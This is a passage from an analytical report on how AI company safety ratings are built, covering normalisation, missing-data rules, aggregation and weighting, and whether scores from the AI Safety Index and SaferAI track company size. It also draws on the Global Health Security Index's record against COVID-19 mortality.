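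Ranks remove the effect of outliers, but they also discard the distances between companies. A company can gain as much by going from 5 papers to 10 as by going from 20 to 200. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, adds that when an index averages ranks, the weights on the underlying quantities are hard to work out. How many points a company gains from one more paper depends on how many papers its nearest competitor has.

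The last column uses the rule from the AI Pluralism Index. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, designed this index to rate how far the people whom AI affects can shape its development. It covers companies and other organisations that build AI, and gives equal weight to four pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. The index converts a count c, such as the number of public consultations, into a score with this formula:

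s(c) = min(1, log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_ref))

The reference count, c_ref, is the 95th percentile among the rated companies, assumed to be 200 in the table. Under this rule, each doubling of a count adds roughly the same amount. Going from 5 to 10 papers adds 0.11, and going from 10 to 20 adds 0.12. This suits an indicator for which the first few papers are more informative about a company than the last hundred.

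The choice of normalisation can decide which company comes first. Suppose the company with 200 papers scores 0.4 on a second, equally weighted indicator, and the company with 20 papers scores 0.9. With min-max normalisation, the company with 200 papers leads by 0.70 to 0.49. The company with 20 papers leads by 0.74 to 0.70 with the logarithmic rule, and by 0.78 to 0.70 with ranks.

None of these methods changes how companies rank on paper count. If larger companies publish more papers, they still score higher on that indicator, and its rank correlation with headcount stays the same. A logarithm or a cap only limits how much a high paper count can make up for low scores on other indicators.

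Equalising the spread can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose four models refuse 96%, 97%, 98% and 98% of harmful requests. Min-max normalisation turns these into 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, so a difference of two percentage points, which might be chance, separates the worst possible score from the best. A fixed scale such as letter grades avoids this, but then an indicator on which all companies do about equally badly has little influence on the ranking.

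### How blanks become scores

Raters also need a rule for companies that publish no evidence on an indicator. The AI Pluralism Index calculates each pillar in three ways. The known-only score averages the indicators that have evidence. The evidence score averages all of them and counts each unknown as 0. The optimistic score counts each unknown as 1. The index also reports coverage, the share of indicators with evidence, which links the three:

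evidence score = known-only score × coverage

optimistic score = evidence score + (1 − coverage)

Two invented companies that do equally well on the indicators with evidence show how much depends on the rule:

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators with evidence | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Known-only score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Evidence score | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Optimistic score | 0.64 | 0.84 |

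When blanks count as zero, the large company scores more than twice as high as the small one. Refinitiv's treatment of missing data can impose the same kind of penalty.

The known-only score removes that penalty but lets a company raise its score by hiding bad results. Suppose the small company's four marks are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Withdrawing the document behind the last mark would raise its known-only score from 0.60 to 0.77. Its evidence score would fall from 0.24 to 0.23, because that score counts blanks as zero, so hiding a bad result can never raise it.

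In the index's pilot results, OpenAI had the highest known-only score (0.32) and the highest coverage (about 40%). Anthropic scored 0.20 with coverage of about 28%. Multiplying each company's score by its coverage gives evidence scores of roughly 0.13 and 0.06, which raises OpenAI's score from 1.6 to 2.3 times Anthropic's. These evidence scores are approximate because coverage can differ between pillars.

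Median coverage was about 18%. An organisation with that coverage and a known-only score of 0.14, which was typical of the lower half, would have an evidence score of about 0.03 and an optimistic score of about 0.85. OpenAI's range would fall inside this one, from 0.13 to 0.73, so the published evidence cannot show which organisation would score higher if everything were known.

Mushkani recommends the evidence score, with minimum levels of coverage, for organisations buying AI, and the known-only score with the full range for research. This makes sense because a buyer can reasonably insist on proof, while a researcher who wants to know how companies behave should not treat a lack of disclosure as evidence of behaviour.

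Separating unknowns from failures is harder than the formulas make it look. The index's general marking guide gives 0 when there is "no verifiable artifact", so a coder still has to decide whether a missing document means a zero or an unknown. Some of the detailed criteria also favour larger organisations even when no data is missing. An advisory body or public consultation earns full credit only if people from several world regions take part, and half credit if they come from one. Mushkani acknowledges that the index leaves out many small community projects and so may give too much prominence to well-resourced developers.

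### When strength in one domain may offset failure in another

A weighted average lets a company make up for any failure with enough success elsewhere. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, treat this as one case of a general formula. When the weights add up to 1, it is:

M(p) = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

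When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which with equal weights is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum, so only the lowest score counts. The lower p is, the less high scores elsewhere can offset a weak domain. EuroSafeAI's worst-case score also takes a minimum, but over different wordings of one question.

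Three invented companies show the effect:

| Company | Testing | Safeguards | Governance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, poorly governed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| Mid-sized, balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Small, little testing | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.1 |

The balanced company comes last on the arithmetic mean and first on the other two. Moving away from the arithmetic mean stops the large company from offsetting poor governance with its testing budget. It also penalises the small company, whose weak domain is the most expensive to improve.

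With the geometric mean, the small company would gain 0.11 by raising testing from 0.1 to 0.2, but only 0.01 by raising governance from 0.9 to 1.0. The arithmetic mean would give it 0.03 for either. Under the geometric mean, a company that cannot afford more testing therefore has little to gain from the improvements it can afford.

The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010. Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe's income was so low that, under the new method, it would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to match the country ranked just above it. The geometric mean is meant to stop countries from neglecting one component, but here progress on health could barely raise the score of a country that was too poor to do well on income.

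A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero. Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have an F in Existential Safety, so all six would tie at the bottom if an F counted as zero. If the rater also coded blanks as zero, one missing document could reduce a company's overall score to zero, regardless of its other grades.

Strength on one measure can reasonably offset weakness on another if both guard against the same harm. For example, a company with excellent outside testers may need fewer testers of its own. But a good whistleblowing policy does not stop a released model from helping someone make a weapon, so averaging its score with the score for misuse safeguards would wrongly let one make up for the other at a fixed rate.

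da Silva Vieira and colleagues also describe limits that other indicators cannot offset. A rater could use an arithmetic mean for most of the score but cap the grade at a D for any company that releases a highly capable model without testing it for dangerous capabilities. A cap leaves small differences alone and reserves the severe penalty for failures the rater considers unacceptable. It is fairest to small companies if it depends on whether someone tested the model adequately, not on how much the company spent or whether its own staff did the work.

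### Equal, expert and data-driven weights

Equal weights are the most common choice and are easy to explain, but the OECD points out that they can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters. They also give more total weight to subjects with more indicators. If the rater in the invented example added a fourth indicator with the same link to headcount as A and B, C's weight would fall to 25% and its share of the variance to 11%. The score's correlation with headcount would rise from 0.84 to 0.91.

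Asking experts to set the weights makes the judgement explicit. In one common procedure, each expert divides 100 tokens among the indicators, and the rater uses the tokens as weights. Experts can give more tokens to indicators that any company can meet, or fewer to two that overlap, but they normally allocate them by importance. In the example, an expert who gave C a third of the tokens would get a score in which C had 22% of the influence. Showing experts the resulting shares and letting them revise their weights would help with this mismatch, but it would not settle disagreements about values. Ravallion found no consensus on the weights of any of the development indices then in use.

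Data-driven weights can reinforce the influence of size, even though they seem to avoid such disagreements. Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to produce their capability score, gives more weight to indicators that move together. If they move together because of size, the first component will largely measure size. The table shows the three-indicator scorecard under several sets of weights.

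| Aim of the weights | A | B | C | C's share of variance | Correlation with headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 22% | 0.84 |
| Equal shares of variance | 30% | 30% | 40% | 33% | 0.77 |
| Equal correlations with the score | 26% | 26% | 48% | 48% | 0.69 |
| Correlation of 0.5 with headcount | 20% | 20% | 60% | 72% | 0.50 |
| First principal component | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |

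The principal component gives no weight to the only indicator unrelated to headcount. Readers of a technical report would still find it credible, because it accounts for 60% of the variation in the three indicators (1.81 / 3).

Ravallion argues that such weights make sense only if all the indicators are proxies for the same thing. That condition was reasonable for the capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues combined, because they wanted to measure what the benchmarks had in common. It fails for a scorecard that covers whistleblowing, dangerous-capability tests and privacy, because a company can do well on one and badly on another. A safety score should reflect those differences.

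The OECD warns that weighting indicators by data quality can favour whatever is easiest to measure. In AI scorecards, that is often what large companies already publish. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each company the weights that produce its highest score. A small company's score could then give little weight to expensive research and a large company's could give little to its incident record, so the two scores would no longer measure the same thing.

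Having few companies is a problem for any method that estimates weights from the data. The OECD advises against principal component analysis when there are few cases relative to indicators. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators and nine companies, so adding or dropping one company could change the weights used to score all the others.

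## Do current AI company ratings track size?

The AI Safety Index ranks its nine companies almost in order of their best models' capability, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Its scores also tend to rise with the computing power each company's AI lab uses, but they are much less closely related to the market value of the whole company. SaferAI's scores show a similar pattern. These results are based on a handful of companies and incomplete figures, and dropping a single company would change several of them.

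### The lab or the whole company

Anyone testing for size bias has to decide whether to measure the size of the lab or of its owner. Google DeepMind is one division of Alphabet, and Meta's AI lab is a small part of Meta. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, notes that xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

The size of an AI lab owned by a larger company can be measured by the lab's own resources or by its parent's, and both choices are defensible. A parent company helps with disclosure by supplying money, lawyers and press officers. But most of Alphabet's employees work on search, advertising and other products, and are not available to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities. The lab's own resources are therefore a better guide to how much testing and research it can do, while the parent's resources are a better guide to how much it could do if the parent chose to pay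 for it.

Ratings are hard to compare with headcount because the staff data are limited and inconsistent. Epoch AI counts only the staff of a company's main AI division, if it has one, and warns that these counts are not directly comparable. OpenAI's total includes support staff, while Google's equivalent staff may work outside its AI division. Epoch AI has only 51 staff counts, spread over many years and 11 companies, and none are for Alibaba. So there is no sound headcount ranking of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, or of the twelve that SaferAI rates.

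Computing power is easier to compare, but the result depends on whether one counts the chips a lab owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but use many of them for other products or rent them out. Among the five American companies in the AI Safety Index, the rank correlation between safety score and computing power used is 0.70. The correlation with computing power owned is about -0.6, because the two companies with the best safety scores own the least. Use is the better measure here, since a rented chip can run a safety test as well as an owned one.

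### Figures for the nine companies

The table uses the best model each company had released by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Capability is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, giving more weight to the informative ones. The scale is arbitrary and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Computing power is the lab's estimated use in December 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, with 90% intervals in brackets.

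| Company | Safety score | Best model | Capability | Computing power used | Market value of whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | High (Alphabet) |
| Meta | 1.32 | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | High |
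| Z.ai | 0.88 | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | No estimate | Low |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | No estimate | Middle (Alibaba) |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | High (SpaceX) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | No estimate | Low |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.3 | No estimate | Low |

This comparison uses market value as a proxy for funding, and its groups are broad because private companies have no daily share price. Companies in the high group were each worth more than $1 trillion in mid-2026. Ruwitch (2026) reported valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic in May and $852 billion for OpenAI in March, which puts both below that threshold.

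Mistral's capability score is for a model from May 2025. A newer Mistral model may well score higher, but it would have to beat DeepSeek's 149.7 to change the ranking.

### How closely the AI Safety Index follows each measure

The rank correlation depends on the difference, d, between each company's position in the two rankings. For n companies without ties, it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

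Anthropic and OpenAI swap first and second place between the safety and capability rankings. Z.ai is fifth for safety and seventh for capability, while xAI is seventh for safety and fifth for capability. The other five companies have the same rank in both. The squared differences in rank add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so the rank correlation is 1 − 60 / 720 = 0.92.

The other two measures need an assumption about the missing figures. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* describes the five American labs as the frontier developers with the most resources, so the other four companies must rank sixth to ninth in computing power. Treating those four as tied gives one estimate, and trying every possible order gives a range. The same method works for the market value groups.

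| Measure | Rank correlation with safety score | Range over every possible order |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of best model | 0.92 | Not needed |
| Computing power the lab uses | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Market value of the whole company | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.62 |

The answer therefore depends on the unit. The highest possible correlation for market value is below the lowest possible correlation for the lab's computing power. A single company's ownership can also change the result, since placing xAI in the middle group, as if SpaceX had never bought it, would raise the market value correlation from 0.42 to 0.60.

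Revenue would probably give a result closer to the one for computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the best safety scores, therefore also earn far more from AI than any Chinese company in the index.

These figures cannot separate the effect of capability from that of computing power. The five American companies rank in almost the same order on both (a correlation of 0.90), because training a capable model takes a lot of computing power.

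However, resources do not guarantee a good score. The intervals for Meta's and Anthropic's estimated computing power overlap, but Meta's safety score is half of Anthropic's. xAI has a more capable model and probably more computing power than Z.ai or Alibaba, yet it scores below both.

The link with capability is also stronger in some domains than in others. The correlations below use the printed letter grades, and companies with the same grade share a rank.

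| Domain | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 0.97 |
| Information Sharing | 0.95 |
| Risk Assessment | 0.94 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.90 |
| Existential Safety | 0.84 |
| Current Harms | 0.72 |

The correlation is weakest in Current Harms, the domain that the Future of Life Institute describes as covering demonstrated outcomes instead of commitments or processes. Z.ai and Alibaba have less capable models than Meta and xAI but do better in this domain. This fits the idea that a rating based on documents favours leading companies more than one based on results. But raising Meta's grade in this domain from a D- to a C would increase the correlation to 0.81, so Meta alone accounts for much of the difference.

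It would be useful to compare the AI Safety Index with a rating of disclosure alone. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index (2023) rates how much developers reveal about their models. If its scores rose with computing power as steeply as the AI Safety Index's do, this would suggest that larger labs get part of their safety scores by publishing more.

### What nine companies can show

With only nine companies, safety scores could correlate strongly with size by chance, even if the two had no real link. By convention, a correlation passes the test for statistical significance if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. For nine companies, that requires an ordinary correlation above about 0.67 or a rank correlation of at least about 0.70. The correlation with capability passes easily, the one with market value fails, and the one with computing power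 passes unless the four missing companies fall in an unfavourable order.

Passing the test says little about how strong the link is. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, shown here for an observed correlation of 0.8:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which is 1.10 when r is 0.8.
2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), which is 0.80 for nine companies. This gives 0.30 and 1.90.
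3. Convert both numbers back to correlations, which gives a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.96.

Size would predict 8% of the variation in scores if the correlation between them were 0.29, and 92% if it were 0.96. Rating 50 companies would narrow the interval to between 0.67 and 0.88, but there are not that many developers near the frontier.

For rank correlations, the method is only approximate. It gives a range of 0.65 to 0.98 for capability and -0.34 to 0.85 for market value. The market value range runs from a modest negative correlation to a very strong positive one, so the result is not evidence that market value has no effect. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on nine companies would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

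The nine companies include most of the frontier developers, so one could argue that they are not a sample. The 0.92 correlation needs no interval if the aim is only to describe the July 2026 scores. The interval matters for predicting whether the next edition, or a scorecard with other companies, would show the same pattern.

The correlation with capability stays between 0.88 and 0.95 whichever company is left out. Replacing Grok 4.20 with xAI's newer Grok 4.3 Beta, which has a lower Epoch AI score of 148.9, raises the correlation to 0.95.

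The capability scores are less certain than the ranking implies. The intervals for Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek all overlap, so the order of these five could easily be different. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune open-weight models more aggressively to benchmarks, which would inflate those models' scores. Correcting for that would probably change little here, since DeepSeek and Mistral already rank lowest.

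### How choosing capable companies affects the result

The Future of Life Institute chose the companies it rated mainly by their position on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model among the ten most capable, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced AI.

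As a result, eight of the nine companies have capability scores within 12 points of each other. Epoch AI gives much lower scores to some other developers' models, such as 131.0 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 123.7 for Amazon's Nova Pro, both from December 2024. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation, as it does among the countries with the lowest scores on the Human Development Index.

If r is the correlation among all developers and u is the spread of capability in the selected group divided by its spread among all developers, the correlation in the selected group is:

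r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation among all developers were 0.8 and the selection halved the spread of capability, the correlation among the selected companies would be only 0.55, assuming a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere. With nine companies, a test would often fail to detect a correlation of that size.

In the AI Safety Index, the link between capability and safety scores is strong despite the selection. It might be stronger among all developers, but we can't infer that from the formula because developers outside the index may follow a different pattern. Suppose the institute added three small developers with less capable models than Mistral's. The correlation would fall from 0.92 to 0.39 if they were careful and each scored 1.5, but rise to 0.96 if they were careless and each scored 0.1. The selection rule mostly excludes careful companies with weak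 models, which are the best counterexamples to the claim that safety scores follow capability.

### SaferAI's twelve companies

SaferAI's list covers a wider range of companies because they qualify by publishing a safety framework, not by having a leading model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores below. The capability column shows each company's highest Epoch score for models released by the end of 2025; a dash means no score was available. The market value groups are also for the end of 2025, when xAI was still a separate company.

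| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Capability | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 149.6 | Middle |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 154.7 | Middle |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | – | Low |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 133.0 | High |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 153.4 | High |
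| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 131.0 | High |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 123.7 | High |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 147.1 | Middle |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | – | High |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | – | Low |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | – | Low |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | – | Low |

NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon are among the most valuable companies in the world, but they score 16% to 18%, about half the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI. G42, a much smaller company from Abu Dhabi, comes third with 24%. The rank correlation between overall score and market value is 0.32, and no ordering of companies within the three groups could raise it above 0.53. With twelve companies, it would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

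Measuring the labs also changes this result. If the seven companies without an estimate of computing power are ranked as tied below the five leading labs, the correlation is 0.66, with a possible range of 0.31 to 0.87. Microsoft and Amazon are very large, but much of their AI hardware serves customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

G42's score calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. People who know the marking criteria can write a document that meets them, even without meaning to. The score still suggests that a company without a leading lab can do well if it gets expert advice. But leaving G42 out raises the scores' correlation with market value from 0.32 to 0.53, and with computing power from 0.66 to 0.78. Much of the evidence against a link with size therefore comes from a company that had the rater's help.

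The correlation between companies' scores and their computing power varies widely across the four dimensions. It is 0.87 for risk identification and 0.86 for risk analysis, but 0.48 for risk treatment and 0.14 for risk governance. Governance includes who makes decisions, who audits them and what the board oversees. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow these practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed. A company can appoint a risk officer without experience with frontier models, but it needs that experience to set a sensible threshold for dangerous capabilities. This would explain why G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon all score higher on governance than Google DeepMind and Meta.

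Capability scores were available for seven of the twelve companies, and their correlation with the overall score is 0.56. With seven companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The result also depends on when capability is measured. Among the five companies that appear in both ratings, the correlation between SaferAI's scores and capability is 0.30 with the best models of December 2025 and 0.80 with those of June 2026. SaferAI's scores are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from new models such as Meta's Muse Spark, which scored about 22 points higher than the company's best model of 2025.

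SaferAI's selection rule also affects the correlation with market value. Six other companies promised to publish a framework and did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Stelling and colleagues name them but do not score them. Each belongs in the low group for market value, or would if it had a market value. Adding all six with a score of zero raises the correlation with market value from 0.32 to 0.68, well above the 0.47 needed for significance at the 5% level with 18 companies. The correlation with computing power barely changes, from 0.66 to 0.68.

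Whether SaferAI's ratings track market value therefore depends on whether one leaves out the companies without a published framework or counts them as zero.

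## When is a link between safety scores and size a fault?

A safety score that rises with size may be accurate. Scores on the AI Safety Index have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the computing power each lab uses. That could mean that well-resourced labs are safer, that reviewers reward what resources buy, or that something else makes some companies both large and well graded. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right, and a rater who mistakes an accurate score for a biased one and removes the effect of size will make it less accurate.

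### Three explanations of one correlation

Larger labs may score higher because they can pay for more real safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, building filters and investigating misuse. They deserve the higher scores if that work reduces harm. If this explanation is right, larger labs should cause less harm for a given amount of use, and a lab's score should not rise when it grows without doing more safety work.

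The rating may instead have size bias, meaning that it rewards things money buys whether or not they reduce harm. Larger companies would then score higher without causing less harm, and a company could raise its score by hiring technical writers and changing nothing else.

A third factor could also drive both size and score. An older company has had more time to raise money and hire people, and to write policies and publish research. A company's home country can also affect both, through how much investors will put in and what the law requires it to publish. If age or regulation explains the link, the link should shrink or disappear among companies of the same age or under the same laws.

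Removing size means comparing each company's score with the score typical for companies as large as it is, much as McGillivray compared countries with others at the same income. Two invented companies show what is at stake:

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 80 | 60 |
| Typical score for a company of that size | 75 | 45 |
| Score after removing size | +5 | +15 |

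The adjustment puts the small company first, but the scores alone don't show whether it should be. If large companies typically score 30 points more only because they write more, the adjusted ranking is correct and the small company is safer. But if they typically score 30 points more because they test more and cause less harm, the published scores were right, and the adjusted ranking would lead a careful buyer to the more dangerous product.

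When a third factor, such as a company's age or the laws it operates under, explains the link between size and safety scores, adjusting for size is the wrong correction, though it may happen to help. The rater should instead compare companies of similar age or under the same laws. If the factor is age, the rater also needs to know whether older companies are safer or have only published more.

### Does the score predict harm better than size does?

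To tell these explanations apart, a rater needs an outcome, meaning evidence of harm or safety that played no part in the score. The decisive question is whether the score predicts that outcome better than size alone. The partial correlation answers it:

partial correlation = (r_so − r_sz × r_oz) / √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_oz²))

Here r_so is the correlation between score and outcome, r_sz between score and size, and r_oz between outcome and size. The result is the correlation between score and outcome after subtracting from each the part that a straight-line fit on size predicts.

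A partial correlation near zero means that the score adds nothing to size, but it does not prove bias. If money bought safety and every company spent the same share of its budget on it, an accurate score would add nothing either, which is the redundancy problem that McGillivray raised about the Human Development Index. The rater therefore also has to check whether size predicts the outcome. For a score that rises with size, the possibilities are:

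| Does size predict less harm? | Does the score predict less harm after adjusting for size? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Larger companies are safer, and the score measures more than size |
| Yes | No | The score tells readers no more than size would |
| No | Yes | The score measures safety but also contains size bias |
| No | No | The score does not measure safety |

Removing the effect of size from a score clearly helps only when the adjusted score predicts less harm and size does not. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with a measure of good outcomes and 0.7 with headcount, while headcount is unrelated to outcomes. The partial correlation between the score and outcomes, controlling for headcount, is 0.5 / √0.51 = 0.70, so the adjusted score predicts outcomes better than the original. If neither size nor the adjusted score predicts harm, removing size makes the score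 fairer to small companies, but it is still useless as a measure of safety.

The same formula can test for a third factor. If company age has a correlation of 0.8 with both size and score, age alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) between size and score. Adjusting for age would then reduce that link to zero.

### The Global Health Security Index

Few ratings ever face a test like this, because only a disaster provides the outcomes to check them against. The Global Health Security Index did, because it came out in October 2019, at about the time the COVID-19 virus began to spread. Economist Impact, a research firm, had scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for outbreaks, using a framework developed with the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The United States ranked first, with 83.5, and the United Kingdom second, with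 77.9.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher health security scores seemed to do worse. *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) followed the UK and the 19 EU members with at least 5 million people. In July 2020, the correlation between their scores and their reported COVID-19 deaths per person was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of that year and was -0.71 by the end of 2021, the direction the index's developers had expected. The virus had reached some countries later than others. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later.

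The study also looked at excess mortality, the number of deaths above what a normal year would bring. By July 2021, excess mortality had a correlation of -0.69 with the index and -0.71 with GDP per person, so a country's wealth predicted its excess deaths just as well as its index score did.

Whether the index added anything to GDP depends on how closely the two were related in these 20 countries, which the study does not report. If their correlation was 0.7, the partial correlation is:

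(-0.69 − 0.7 × -0.71) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.71²)) = -0.193 / 0.503 = -0.38

GDP alone predicts 50% of the variation in excess mortality. The table shows how much the index adds under other assumptions.

| Assumed correlation between index and GDP | Partial correlation of index with excess mortality | Variation that index and GDP predict together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | -0.59 | 68% |
| 0.6 | -0.47 | 61% |
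| 0.7 | -0.38 | 58% |
| 0.8 | -0.29 | 55% |
| 0.9 | -0.17 | 52% |

With 20 countries, a partial correlation has to be stronger than about 0.46 in either direction to be statistically significant. The index would pass this test if its correlation with GDP were 0.6 and fail if it were 0.7. That correlation is about 0.45 worldwide, but it could be quite different within Europe. The study therefore cannot show whether the index measured preparedness or mostly wealth.

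### What larger studies found

Researchers with data on more countries had to deal with two distortions that make well-prepared countries look bad. Rich countries record more of their COVID-19 deaths, and they have older populations, which the disease hits harder. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that, with income held constant, each additional 10% on the index was associated with 3% more reported deaths in a country's first 300 days. After the researchers corrected for unrecorded deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after they also adjusted for age, 10% fewer. Only the last estimate was close to statistically significant.

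In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues divided excess deaths in each of 183 countries by the number the country would have had with American death rates at each age. The index's correlation with excess mortality was +0.11 before this adjustment for age and -0.39 after it. With GDP per person held constant, a score five points higher was still associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The average ratio worldwide was 1.79.

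This looks like added predictive value, but the link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates of deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. They point out that those estimates rely more on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, which poorer countries undercount. That is a fair defence, but the result still depends on one model's estimate of unrecorded deaths. Three of the eight researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped develop the index.

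Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in a briefing also called *The Global Health Security Index*, separated 47 islands from 142 other countries and territories. Among the non-islands, higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths even after adjusting for GDP and government corruption. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer. Scores did not predict excess deaths on islands, which averaged 59 per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because they could close their borders. Many early studies had put islands in the same sample as other countries, where an island with a poor health system and few deaths counts as evidence against the index.

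Not every study finds that the index predicts deaths beyond what wealth predicts. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker within the advanced economies and within the emerging ones, and in most years it was not significant in either group. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index may work better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real link harder to detect, so their result does not refute Boyd's.

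How researchers adjust for wealth matters too. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, the link between income and deaths seems to flatten out among the richest countries. If it does, a straight-line adjustment leaves some of the effect of wealth in the data, where it can be mistaken for an effect of the index. Boyd and colleagues reduced this problem by using the logarithm of GDP. A rater adjusting AI safety scores for headcount would face the same problem, and headcount figures that are not comparable between companies would make it worse.

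The index probably carried some information about deaths beyond what income explained, at least outside islands. Much of that information came from the "risk environment" category, which covers government effectiveness, public trust and inequality. In Ledesma's study, this category had the strongest link with lower mortality, while the link with health-system capacity was no longer clear after adjusting for income. The United States ranked first overall but 30th of 57 high-income countries on risk environment. Its laboratories and response plans had not made up for weaknesses in how the country was run, and 40 of the 57 had lower age-adjusted mortality.

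### Does a score have to predict anything?

The index's developers reject the idea that it should forecast deaths. Rose, Paterra and colleagues, in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes*, compare it to an inspection of fire alarms and evacuation plans. An inspection cannot show whether people will leave when the alarm rings, but the alarms are still worth having. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, add that such measures exist to find gaps that countries can fill. Good political leadership matters a great deal in a pandemic, but countries cannot hold each other accountable for it.

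This is a convincing defence of a checklist, because a company that learns it has no whistleblowing policy can use that information whether or not companies with such policies cause less harm. It is a weaker defence of a ranking, because ranking countries or companies by total score implies that the higher ones are better placed, and readers will act on that. If the total predicts nothing that size doesn't, the rater could publish the checklist without the total.

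### What could count as an outcome for AI companies?

A rater of AI companies cannot wait for a catastrophe to check its grades. The gravest risks may never produce an outcome to check them against, so the test has to rely on lesser harms and substitute measures.

Incidents are the obvious candidate. But a raw count makes companies look worse if they have many users or report their own problems, much as raw COVID-19 figures made countries look worse if they recorded their deaths well. Dividing by the number of users would help, but the count would be most useful if it were collected by a regulator that required every developer to report the same kinds of incident.

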